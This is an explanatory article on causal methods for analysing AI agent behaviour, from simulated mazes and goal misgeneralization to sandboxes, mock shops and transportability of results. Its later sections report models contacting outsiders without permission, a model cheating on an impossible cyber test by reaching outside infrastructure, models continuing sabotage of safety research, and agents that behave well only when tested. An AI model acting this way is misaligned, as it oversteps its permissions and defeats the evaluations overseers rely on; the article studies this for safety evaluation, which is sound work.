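# Causal analysis of AI agent behaviour in environments that cannot be simulated

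## What is a causal claim about an agent, and how does a simulator test it?

Causal analysis of agent behaviour is the study of why an AI agent acts as it does. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions and receives observations in return, such as a program that plays a maze game, a language model that handles refund requests, or the software that drives a car. Its environment is everything outside it that responds to those actions, including people and other agents. The analyst changes one thing in the environment, keeps the rest the same, and observes what the agent does differently. The mathematics comes from causal modelling, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces to the statistics of the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright.

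Safety researchers care why an agent behaves as it does because good behaviour can have a bad explanation. A car that brakes for red lights and a car that brakes whenever the traffic around it brakes look alike on a busy road, but only the first stops at a red light when the junction is empty. In a simulator, an engineer can set up the empty junction in minutes. But many agents now work in open environments, which are real settings, such as the web, a market or a road, that the analyst can neither copy nor reset. Every method for studying agents there gives up something that a simulator provides, so it makes sense to start with the simulator.

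A causal claim about an agent is a claim about cases that may never have occurred. Saying that the agent went left because the reward was on the left implies that it would have gone right if the reward had been on the right. Google DeepMind (2022) proposed defining agents in similar terms, as systems that adapt their behaviour when the way their actions influence the world changes.

### The loop and the seed

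The usual formal picture of an agent is a loop. The world is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of it, usually a partial one. The agent updates its memory and chooses an action. The action changes the world, and the loop goes round again. Déletang and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a technical report from the AI laboratory DeepMind, start from this loop and make all the chance in it explicit. With W for the world, O for the observation, M for memory, A for the action and t for the time step, their scheme comes to four equations:

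Oₜ = g(Wₜ, ω)

Mₜ = h(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, ω)

Aₜ = π(Mₜ, ω)

Wₜ₊₁ = f(Wₜ, Aₜ, ω)

Statisticians call such a set of equations a structural causal model. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some noise. As in a computer program, the equals sign assigns the value of the right-hand side to the variable on the left. ω stands for all the randomness in the run. In software, that randomness comes from a random seed, a starting number from which the program computes all its apparently random draws. Once ω is fixed, the same start gives the same run every time.

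*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the same loop for agents built on language models, using a customer-support agent as an example. The world holds the order database, the clock and the support queue. The model reads the conversation so far, the refund policy and the results of earlier look-ups, then writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary software turns that reply into an action. Chance enters when the program picks the next token. In a toy case, the model gives "look up the order" a probability of about 64%, "escalate the case" 20%, "ask for clarification" 14% and "deny the request" 2%. The program lays these end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and takes the option it falls on. A draw of 0.50 sends the agent to the order database, while a draw of 0.70 sends the same customer to a human. Using the same seed again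 produces the same draw and therefore the same action.

In practice, determinism takes engineering. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Thinking Machines asked one large model for an account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with sampling switched off so that the model always took its top-ranked token. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens and then split over whether Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" or "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles many requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

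If two runs can differ when the analyst has changed nothing, comparing one run with a change to one run without it gives little evidence of what the change caused. The analyst must either remove this variation or average over many runs. A seed controls only the software's own random choices. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it cannot keep a webpage or a database row from changing.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

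Suppose the support agent's logs show that it escalates more often when customers write in capital letters. That could mean several things. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which helps to distinguish them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) nicknames the levels seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing is about association, written P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x. Here it is the share of messages in capitals that were escalated, which anyone with the logs can calculate.

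Doing, or intervention, means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside instead of waiting for it to occur. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome Y under an intervention as P(Y | do(X = x)). An example is how often the agent would escalate if somebody retyped every message in capitals, whatever its content. That rate may be quite different from the escalation rate for messages in capitals in the logs, because customers who dispute large sums may be more likely to write in capitals, and the agent may escalate large sums anyway. The size of the sum is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect and so makes them vary together, even if capitals have no effect on the agent.

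In a structural causal model, the do-operator replaces the equation that normally produces X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Capitals then carry no information about the sum in dispute, so any remaining difference in escalation must come from the capitals. The interventionist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system. It need not involve human action, so a power cut can be an intervention.

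Imagining is about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, one customer wrote in capitals on Tuesday, and the agent escalated. The counterfactual question is whether the agent would have escalated if the same customer had written the same complaint normally. An intervention shows the effect of capitals on messages in general, while this question concerns a single message whose outcome is already on record. The answer is written P(Yₓ | x′, y′), the distribution of Y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. To calculate it, the analyst infers the noise ω from what happened, performs the surgery that sets X to x, and runs the equations again with the same ω. Inferring ω is the hard part in medicine, where it includes everything unrecorded about the patient, but in a simulator ω is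 the seed, which the analyst can look up.

Collecting more data at one level does not generally make it possible to answer questions at a higher one. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) state this precisely by showing that answering a question at some level requires knowledge from that level or above. A record of what happened can still support a conclusion about what would happen under an intervention, but only when combined with information or assumptions from outside the record. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) similarly define the field by its need for assumptions that the study of associations does not require. Those assumptions may be reasonable, but the analyst has to supply and defend them.

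### What a simulator lets the analyst do

The DeepMind method runs experiments on an agent in a simulator. The analyst can reset the simulator to the same starting state as often as needed, or change the random seed so that the same scene plays out with different chance events. The analyst can also rewind a run to some point in the middle and continue it in several different ways, or force events that would never occur unaided, such as a sudden shove that moves the agent across a corridor. Forced events serve as interventions, and rewinding a run while keeping its original seed lets the analyst test counterfactuals.

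The analyst first watches some runs, forms a hypothesis about which variables matter, and draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The analyst then collects more runs, manipulating variables where the hypothesis requires it, and uses them to estimate the graph's probabilities. The finished model can then be used to answer questions about the agent's behaviour, so the analyst doesn't need to inspect its neural network. Déletang and colleagues work through six such questions and argue that observation alone can't answer any of them.

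*CAMO* (2026), a more recent system that looks for causes in simulated crowds of language-model agents, shows how closely controlled a comparison can be. It runs simulations in pairs. Both runs start from the same saved state, with the same random seeds, agents, instructions and environment rules, and differ only in the variable under study. Because both runs share the same randomness, its effects largely cancel when the analyst compares them. *CAMO* treats the result as causal evidence about that simulator only.

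### The maze with grass and sand

One of the six DeepMind cases shows the main difficulty in a simple form. An agent walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turns left or right. A reward pill lies at one end of the crossbar, and the run finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is either grass or sand. In the mazes on which agent A trained, the floor was one surface when the pill was on the left and the other when it was on the right. An agent could therefore do very well either by going to the pill or by ignoring it and using the floor to decide which way to turn.

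Two trained agents, A and B, both find the reward about 99% of the time when the analyst observes them without intervening, so on that evidence they are equally good.

Let R be the side of the reward, F the floor and T the side where the agent ends up. Some rule in the construction of the mazes, C, sets both R and F, and the agent's choice may depend on R, on F or on both. The association between R and T can then have two sources. The pill may attract the agent. Or the pill may only be a sign of C, which also sets the floor, which the agent follows. To isolate the pull of the pill, the analyst uses the adjustment formula:

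P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) · P(F = f)

With the pill on the left, one finds how often the agent goes left on grass and how often it goes left on sand, then averages the two figures, weighting each by how common that floor is overall. The plain association, P(T = left | R = left), describes seeing the pill on the left rather than putting it there. It differs only in its weights, which are P(F = f | R = left), how common each floor is when the pill is on the left. The formula is valid here because C can create a misleading link between the pill and the agent's choice only through the floor.

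When the pill is on the left, an agent that follows only the floor always goes left on the floor that usually signals left, and never on the other floor. When the analyst watches ordinary mazes, the usual floor gets nearly all the weight, so the agent scores close to 100%. If each floor instead appears half the time regardless of where the pill is, the agent scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0, or 50%. An agent that goes to the pill scores 100% with either set of weights.

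| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the reward, when the analyst only watches | about 99% | about 99% |
| Goes left, when the analyst sets the reward to the left | about 54% | 99.6% |
| Goes right, when the analyst sets the reward to the right | about 47% | 99.6% |

Agent A's results are within a few points of those of an agent that only follows the floor, while agent B goes to the pill. When the analyst instead sets the floor and lets the pill vary, agent A goes in the direction the floor indicates, and agent B goes left and right about equally often.

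Observing the two agents in ordinary mazes could not have told them apart, because they behave almost identically there and more runs would only have measured two nearly equal percentages more precisely. Applying the adjustment formula to the recorded runs does not solve this either. One of its terms is the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor points right. If pill and floor never disagree in the data, there are no runs from which to estimate that term, so the formula cannot be computed. This violates the overlap condition, which requires every situation one asks about to occur often enough in the data. In a simulator, the analyst can easily fix this by building a maze where pill and floor disagree and running the agent in it.

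The result appears in more than one maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right part of a maze. When the experimenters moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. In a variant, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line, so colour and shape always occurred together. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line to show which feature had mattered to the agent. The training reward had been correct throughout. The paper's suggested remedies include more varied training environments, which would break up such coincidences before the agent learned to rely on them.

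The DeepMind report also describes a test of whether an agent relies on internal memory. An agent that sees a cue at the start of a corridor and acts on it at the far end may have stored the cue in memory, or it may have walked along the wall on the side the cue indicated and used its position as a reminder. The analyst can distinguish the two by moving the agent to the opposite wall halfway along. An agent that stored the cue in memory still turns correctly, while one that relied on the wall turns the wrong way.

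### From mazes to language models

Simulators now exist for language-model agents too. In Petri, a tool released by the AI company Anthropic, one language model, the auditor, simulates a workplace for another. The auditor writes the users' messages, makes up the results of tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. In one study, Anthropic researchers gave seven models from 2025 routine office tasks in a fictional organisation, with evidence of wrongdoing buried in the files. Some models tried to report it to outsiders without permission. To find out why, the researchers removed one element of the scenario at a time and held the others constant.

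The freedom to act granted in the instructions mattered most. Without it, GPT-5's average whistleblowing score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05, and every other model dropped to its lowest or nearly its lowest score. The complicity of the organisation's leaders and the seriousness of the wrongdoing also had consistent effects. Some models even tried to report supposed crimes that were harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that the form of the story caused some of the reporting that an observer would attribute to concern about harm. An observer could not have learned this from transcripts about real fraud, because the story and the harm always occur together in them.

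This setup gives less control than the maze. The auditor adapts to whatever its target does, so two conversations that start with one difference soon differ in many ways. Some of those later differences are real effects of the change, and some come from the auditor's improvisation. Averaging over many conversations reduces the second kind but doesn't remove it from any single comparison.

### The limits of the method

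Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right hypothesis is laborious. They had to think of the floor as a possible cue before they could test it. Suppose a lamp had always hung above the pill and moved with it. An agent that followed the lamp would have passed the floor test, and the analyst would have wrongly concluded that it was seeking the reward. An intervention rules out only the rival explanations that the analyst thought to test, and an office full of emails allows far more of these explanations than a T-shaped maze does.

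*DoVer* (2026) describes a system that automates some of the debugging of teams of language-model agents. Searching a log for the faulty step, it argues, leaves engineers with untested hypotheses, so the system intervenes at the suspected step and runs the task again. *DoVer* also reports that several different interventions can each repair the same failed task. Such a failure has no single cause, so a sensible causal claim about it has to specify the intervention.

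The DeepMind report also left its uncertainty unquantified, by its own account. The difference between agents A and B is clear without much statistics, but without an interval around each figure, a reader cannot tell whether the gap between agent A's 54% and 47% reflects a slight preference for the left or only chance. In later work, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated deployment 20 times per model and reported 95% confidence intervals for the rates. With so few runs, the intervals are wide. If an agent misbehaves in 19 of 20 runs, the interval for its true rate runs from about 76% to 99%. The intervals also cover only sampling variation, not any mistakes by the language model that graded the runs.

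## What is lost when the environment cannot be copied or reset?

In an open environment, the analyst can still control the agent but not the world. Of the four equations in the agent's loop, the two for memory and action, h and π, are software, so anyone who has it can run them again on any input. Nobody has the code for the other two, g and f, which describe the world.

Suppose the customer-support agent offered a customer a voucher, and the customer accepted. An analyst can reload the conversation from just before the offer, delete a line of the refund policy and see whether the agent now offers a full refund. This tests how the line affects the agent's offer. But if the agent does offer a refund, someone would have to make up the customer's reply to continue the conversation, because the real customer never received that offer.

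| What a simulator allows | For the agent, in an open environment | For the world around it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting again from the same state | Yes, from a saved copy of the software and its memory | No |
| Changing the chance events | Yes, with a new seed | No |
| Rewinding and taking another branch | Yes, as far as the next action | No, because the world never responded to that action |
| Editing what the agent sees | Yes, for a copy of the agent | The edit leaves the world as it was |
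| Forcing an event | Yes, by overriding an action | Sometimes, but live and with real consequences |

Each "yes" in the table assumes access to the agent's software. An outside analyst who reaches a model through a company's servers may be unable to fix the seed or save the memory. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten artificial websites that respond identically whenever an agent repeats the same actions. Whole runs on these websites may still differ because the model samples randomly or the company serving it makes changes.

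The missing response matters more when the agent disturbs its surroundings more. Stock trading is a clean example because exchanges record every order. In *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022), a trading agent acts in a replay of historical orders from American exchanges. The replay is perfect by definition if the agent places no orders, and should still be accurate if it places small ones, provided that small orders barely affect what other traders do next. *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) points out that the traders behind the later orders never saw the agent's order and might have acted differently if they had. The more the agent trades, the less the replay resembles the market those traders saw. An agent that only reads webpages is much like a trader who places no orders, but one that posts, buys or negotiates may change what others do next.

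### Why some environments resist simulation

An analyst who can't copy the real world might still try to model it, but would face several obstacles that need different remedies.

Sometimes an environment cannot be simulated because nobody knows the mechanisms behind it. Engineers understand the physics of a car braking on a wet road well enough to simulate it, but they have no such equations for how a pedestrian who sees the car slow down decides whether to cross. Bareinboim and colleagues draw the same contrast between physics, where scientists often work out the mechanisms, and complex systems involving people, where this may be impossible. People also respond to the agent itself, so records of how they behaved before it arrived may mislead. Other agents can change their strategies as they learn, in which case a model fitted last month describes strategies they no longer use.

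Rare events leave the modeller with few examples to learn from. Irreversible harm rules out many of the experiments that would test a description of the system, though it doesn't make the system harder to describe. If the environment keeps changing, even a good copy goes out of date.

On the web, constant change causes much of the trouble. WebVoyager, a widely used test of web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, and more than 75 of them contain fixed dates. One is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024, which no agent can now book. *WebHarbor* (2026) found that site changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks obsolete, and that anti-bot software blocked about 38% of the tasks in another live test, Online-Mind2Web. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that such blocking will become more restrictive.

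Two runs on the same live site can also differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists the user's location, the time of day and temporary server changes. The sports site ESPN, for instance, may show or hide ice hockey on its homepage depending on the visitor's country. When Akkil and colleagues tested OpenAI's browsing agent Operator on a revised version of WebVoyager, it completed 68.6% of the tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original. The revision changed the tasks, the dates and the grading rules, so the two figures alone can't show how much each change contributed to the gap.

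Copying the sites would remove only part of this variation. *WebHarbor*'s 57 contributors spent about five months rebuilding 153 sites, and they rebuilt only what their chosen tasks required. They considered it impractical to reproduce Amazon's whole catalogue or all of YouTube's videos.

Markets are hard to copy mainly because of the other participants. Suppose a trading agent buys a large block of shares and the price rises. The exchange's rules for matching orders are public and easy to simulate, but the analyst needs to know whether the price would have risen anyway, and that depends on traders who were watching the agent and one another. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out that each trading day happens once, so nobody can repeat a live result, and two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) argues that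 a simulated market doesn't avoid the problem, because its price responses need calibrating against real trades of a relevant size.

In physical environments, the main obstacles to causal analysis are the rarity of comparable events and the risk of irreversible harm. If a child runs out from behind a parked van and a driverless car brakes too late, an engineer may want to know whether the car would have stopped in time without the van there. The engineer can run the car's software on an edited recording with the van removed and test the brakes on a track with a dummy. But nobody may send a child into the road again, and few earlier cases will match this one closely.

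### Why a longer log does not help

A small test in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* shows why logs may not make up for the missing experiments, even though companies can log a great deal of what their agents see and do.

Two agents, blue and red, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One, the leader, picks its direction at random. The other, the imitator, tries to match the leader but makes a random move 10% of the time. The analyst has to work out which agent is the leader.

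In the log, blue and red usually go the same way. Write B for blue's move and R for red's. If blue leads, the probability of any pair of moves is P(B) · P(R | B). If red leads, it is P(R) · P(B | R). Both products equal P(B, R), so every line of the log fits the two hypotheses equally well. An analyst who initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to blue leading will still assign 0.5 after a million lines.

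Now the analyst pushes red to the left and watches blue. If red is the leader, blue will probably follow. If blue is the leader, it takes no notice of red and goes left only half the time. The analyst can then weigh each hypothesis by how probable it made blue's move:

P(blue leads | do(R = left), B = right) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.11) ≈ 0.82

P(blue leads | do(R = left), B = left) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.89) ≈ 0.36

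The 0.89 is the share of moves that the imitator copies correctly, worked back from the published beliefs of 0.823 and 0.361. (The stated 10% of random moves would imply 95%, since half of those moves match by luck, and would give beliefs of about 0.91 and 0.34. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.)

One push doesn't settle whether blue leads, especially if blue goes left, because a leading blue would go left half the time anyway. But evidence now accumulates with each push. If blue follows five pushes in a row, the probability that it leads falls to about 5%.

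Timestamps in real logs often help identify what caused what, but they can also mislead. Déletang and colleagues warn that a cause and its effect may appear at the same time or in reverse order. For example, a trading agent that expects a rival to buy at noon may buy at 11:59, and the log will then show the agent's purchase first, even though it was a response to the rival's expected purchase.

The push itself required someone able to move red, but not a copy of the corridor or a reset. Interventions are therefore still possible in open environments, but they are slower, more expensive and sometimes dangerous, and an analyst who has only the logs can't make any.

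### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the corridor is a typical case. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one of Pearl's three levels leaves some questions at the levels above it open, because another model would produce exactly the same data at the lower level but give different answers to those questions.

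"Almost every" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which Y always copies X, with no noise, so experiments are enough to answer every counterfactual question about the two. But where the theorem applies, experiments leave some counterfactual questions unanswered, even with unlimited computing power.

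The corridor example shows the gap between seeing and doing. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between doing and imagining with a trial in which half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated. These results don't determine whether a particular treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

Suppose a patient receives a treatment and dies. In one possible world, the treatment does nothing, survival depends on a hidden coin flip, and the patient would have died anyway. In another, the coin flip decides whether each patient survives only with the treatment or only without it, so this patient would have lived if untreated. Both worlds produce the same records and the same trial results, however large the trial, but the treatment caused this patient's death only in the second. Nobody can find out which world is real by going back and withholding the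 treatment from the same patient.

The theorem rules out such inferences only when the analyst has nothing but the lower level's data, and a footnote in the same chapter warns against reading it as a general impossibility result. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies how much some added assumptions help. Knowing the causal graph closes the gap between seeing and doing if the overlap condition holds. If there are hidden common causes, part of the gap remains even when the analyst knows how the observed variables are connected.

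The theorem also does not rule out partial answers. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) shows that experimental data can limit a counterfactual probability to a range, called an interval of ambiguity. Suppose that in a randomised trial 80% of customers who receive an instant refund drop their complaint, against 20% of those who don't. For a customer who received the refund and dropped the complaint, the probability that they would not have dropped it without the refund is at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%, and could be as high as 100%. That range may be precise enough for a decision. In the trial where half the patients in each group survive, the same calculation gives a range from 0 to 100%.

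### Inferring a counterfactual from similar agents

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* offers a fallback for when no realistic simulation exists, or when the analyst is not allowed to use one because the technology is proprietary. Instead of running an experiment, the analyst relies on what they already know about the behaviour of a reference population, a group of similar agents.

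In the example, a building has two identical rooms, each holding a red pill and a green pill. One of two gates opens at random, and the run ends when the agent takes a pill. The analyst sees an unknown agent take the red pill in a single run and wants to know which pill it would have taken if the other gate had opened.

To answer this without running the agent again, the researchers trained two reference agents, one rewarded for red pills and one for green, and recorded how often each took which colour. They assumed the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. Given that the agent took the red pill, the probability that it was the red type was 0.996, and the probability that it would also have taken red behind the other gate was 0.992. The second figure is close to the first because the red type takes red with probability 0.996. It equals 0.996 × 0.996, plus a negligible 0.004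 × 0.004 for the chance that the agent is the green type and would take red by mistake at both gates.

A single observation gives a probability as high as 0.992 mostly because the analysis assumes that only two types of agent exist. Suppose there is also a third type, which takes red behind the right gate and green behind the left, and all three types are equally likely beforehand. If the analyst saw the agent take red behind the right gate, the red-lover and the third type explain this equally well, so the probability of red behind the left gate drops to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues accept the general point, writing that without a suitable reference class the analyst can't hope to make meaningful counterfactual claims.

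### Can anyone check such a claim?

They also concede, citing the statistician Philip Dawid, that counterfactuals of this kind can't be verified empirically. Dawid objects that nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same case. Dawid and Musio give the example of a woman who took a cholesterol drug for three years and developed diabetes. Asking whether the drug caused her diabetes means comparing the real world with one in which she didn't take it, which nobody can observe. Somebody also has to choose what stays the same in that imagined world, and Dawid and Musio call this choice "a matter of imagination rather than science".

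The gated room contains a choice of this sort. The figure of 0.992 assumes that the agent's random draw in the imagined run is independent of its draw in the real one. If both runs shared the same draw, the answer would be 1. The difference is tiny here because the reference agents rarely slip. For an agent that picks pills at random, the answer is 50% with independent draws and 100% with a shared draw, and no record of its choices can show which assumption is right.

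Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals are shorthand for predictions. To claim that aspirin cured someone's headache is to predict that it will probably help that person next time, and anyone can test this by following people through several headaches. The test assumes that the person doesn't change between headaches. Pearl added that if a counterfactual matters to a decision, the results of the decision will test it. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) comes closer to Dawid. Many counterfactual statements cannot be refuted by any randomised experiment, so it separates what experiments can test from what the analyst has to choose.

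For AI agents, what is lost depends on whether the question is about the agent or its environment. Pearl's condition that the subject stay unchanged between trials is hard to meet with people, but a saved copy of an agent doesn't remember the last trial. If the developer also recorded the random seed, an analyst can change what the copy observes and see what it does, without needing a reference population. Dawid's objection still applies fully to others in the environment, such as customers, rival traders and pedestrians, and to any agent that the analyst can watch but not run.

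### Does a new frontier model have a reference population?

An outside analyst may well be in that last position with a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). Whether a new frontier model has a reference population depends on which agents count as similar.

Other copies of the same model are the closest match for a deployed copy. If that copy does something strange, the developer can run thousands more on similar tasks and count how many do the same. These runs are a good reference population for the single run, as long as the tasks are similar. But the copies share whatever flaws their training produced, so a thousand copies behaving well in one situation is weak evidence about how they would behave in a situation none of them has faced.

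Older models and competitors' models are less alike, though some patterns hold across them. In Anthropic's whistleblowing experiments, all seven models reported wrongdoing less often when their instructions no longer granted them freedom to act. It would be reasonable to expect the same of an eighth model, but the size of the drop would be harder to predict.

The gated-room method would also require training one reference agent for each hypothesis. This is easy with pills and gates. For a frontier model, it would mean training systems of similar ability with known aims, and thinking of the right aims in advance. The need to anticipate those aims is the method's greatest weakness. People worry about a new model partly because it may have a strategy that no earlier model had, such as behaving well only when it judges that it is being tested. If no reference agent behaves that way, and the analyst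 therefore gives the strategy a probability of zero, no later observation can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

A developer could test how far to trust such a population by predicting the behaviour of its own previous model using only the models before it. Good predictions would justify using the population to predict everyday behaviour. They would be much weaker evidence that it can predict a strategy that first appears in the newest model.

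## What does behaviour in a sandbox tell us about behaviour outside it?

An analyst who can't reset the real web or a real company's network can build a sandbox and experiment on that instead. A sandbox is an isolated test environment that resembles a real one but isn't fitted to any particular real system. The T-shaped maze was the agent's whole world, so a finding about the maze needed no further defence. But a sandbox stands in for a real environment, so anyone who relies on it has to explain why an agent that behaves well in the sandbox should also behave well outside it.

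### Websites, networks and invented tools

One kind of sandbox is a rebuilt website. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, copies 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, and sets 112 tasks on them, such as booking a stay and messaging the host. Every price, message and date is frozen, so the same actions always lead to the same pages. The researchers can also switch on problems that an outsider could never arrange on the live site, such as a ride-hailing app failing to find a driver. To make testing practical, they logged the agent in beforehand and removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots out. These changes matter little for measuring whether an agent can book a room. But a safety analyst may want to know whether an agent that meets a barrier against bots will stop or look for a way round it, which can't be tested on a site without such barriers.

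Security researchers test agents on cyber ranges, which are isolated computer networks for an agent to attack. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's two ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate on the harder range runs from about 11% to 60%. The tests also covered only those two networks. A real company may have security staff who notice an intruder and cut the connection, or old software that the ranges don't include.

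In the kind of sandbox that is easiest to build, a language model invents the replies of the agent's tools, as in Petri. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) describes an early example, ToolEmu. Because nobody had to build the tools, the tests could cover 36 high-stakes ones in 144 cases. Human reviewers checked the failures that the system flagged and judged that 68.8% would also be failures in the real world. The rest, nearly a third, came from the simulation or the automatic grading. Because the check started from flagged failures, it gives little evidence about dangerous behaviour that the invented replies never brought out.

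### A randomised experiment in a mock shop

Sandboxes are most useful for finding out what causes a choice. On a real shopping site, the products at the top of the page are often there because they sell well. If a shopping agent keeps buying them, its logs can't show whether the products themselves or their position caused the choice.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, separated the two in a mock store. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, with listings taken from Amazon in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. They generated 500 pages for each category, and on every page they shuffled the positions, assigned tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, and slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts. The agent saw a screenshot, was told to pick something that would suit a typical person, and put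 one product in the cart.

To turn the choices into effects, they fitted a standard model from economics, the conditional logit. It gives each product j on the page a score Uⱼ, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is then

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies exp(U) by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance then has a weight of 0.29 against 0.90 for the rest of the page, so its chance rises to about 24%.

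| Change to a product the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating raised by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position strongly affected the agents' choices. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. If all eight products were identical, an agent unaffected by position would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The fitted effects imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the bottom-right product 4.5% of the time and the product in the top row's second column about 27% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

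Because each product's position was random, these effects are causal, at least in the mock store. They may not last long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top. All three models date from 2025, and a newer model would need its own test.

Randomisation doesn't show whether the effects hold in a real store. The mock store had no product pages, so the agent chose from what it could see in one screenshot. Listing order might affect the choice much less if an agent opens five product pages and reads the reviews. But the agent might only ever open the top five listings, in which case order would still determine which products it considers.

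### When a result carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when an experimental result from one place applies in another, a property they call transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they start from a causal graph and mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. If the marked differences can't affect the outcome, the result carries over unchanged. If they can, the analyst looks for a set of measured variables, Z, such that once Z is known, the differences between the places make no further difference to the outcome. In the simplest case, where Z describes the situation before the agent acts, the result for the new place is

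P\*(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z) · P\*(Z = z)

The star marks the new place. The first term comes from the experiment, and the second requires only counting how often each situation occurs in the new place, which ordinary records can often provide. The formula looks like the one for the maze with grass and sand, except that the weights now come from the new place.

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 2% of ordinary tasks and in 20% of tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Impossible tasks seem to bring out odd behaviour. UK AISI describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure.

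If 10% of the tasks in the sandbox are impossible, the overall rate of harm there is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Real customers may ask for impossible things more often than test designers do. If 40% of the tasks in deployment are impossible, the rate becomes

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

The agent is the same in both places, but it does harm more than twice as often in deployment. A developer who published only the 3.8% figure would mislead people, even though the measurement was correct. Publishing the two rates separately would let each customer weight them by their own mix of tasks.

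Often we don't know how frequently a situation tested in a sandbox arises in deployment. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which models worked as research agents inside a simulated AI company. None of the four Claude models sabotaged the research unprompted. The institute then gave them tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. The risk implied by that 7% depends on how often a deployed model takes over a task with sabotage already under way, perhaps started by another model. Nobody knows that frequency, but if it were one task in 10,000, this route would produce about seven cases of continued sabotage per million tasks.

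Reweighting works only if the rates within each group are the same inside and outside the sandbox. The 20% rate for impossible tasks may not hold outside it, for instance if real customers with impossible requests are also angry and in a hurry. The analyst could add anger and hurry to Z, but would then need enough sandbox runs for every combination of the variables in Z. Some situations may never occur in the sandbox, like the CAPTCHAs missing from the rebuilt websites, and then the overlap condition fails.

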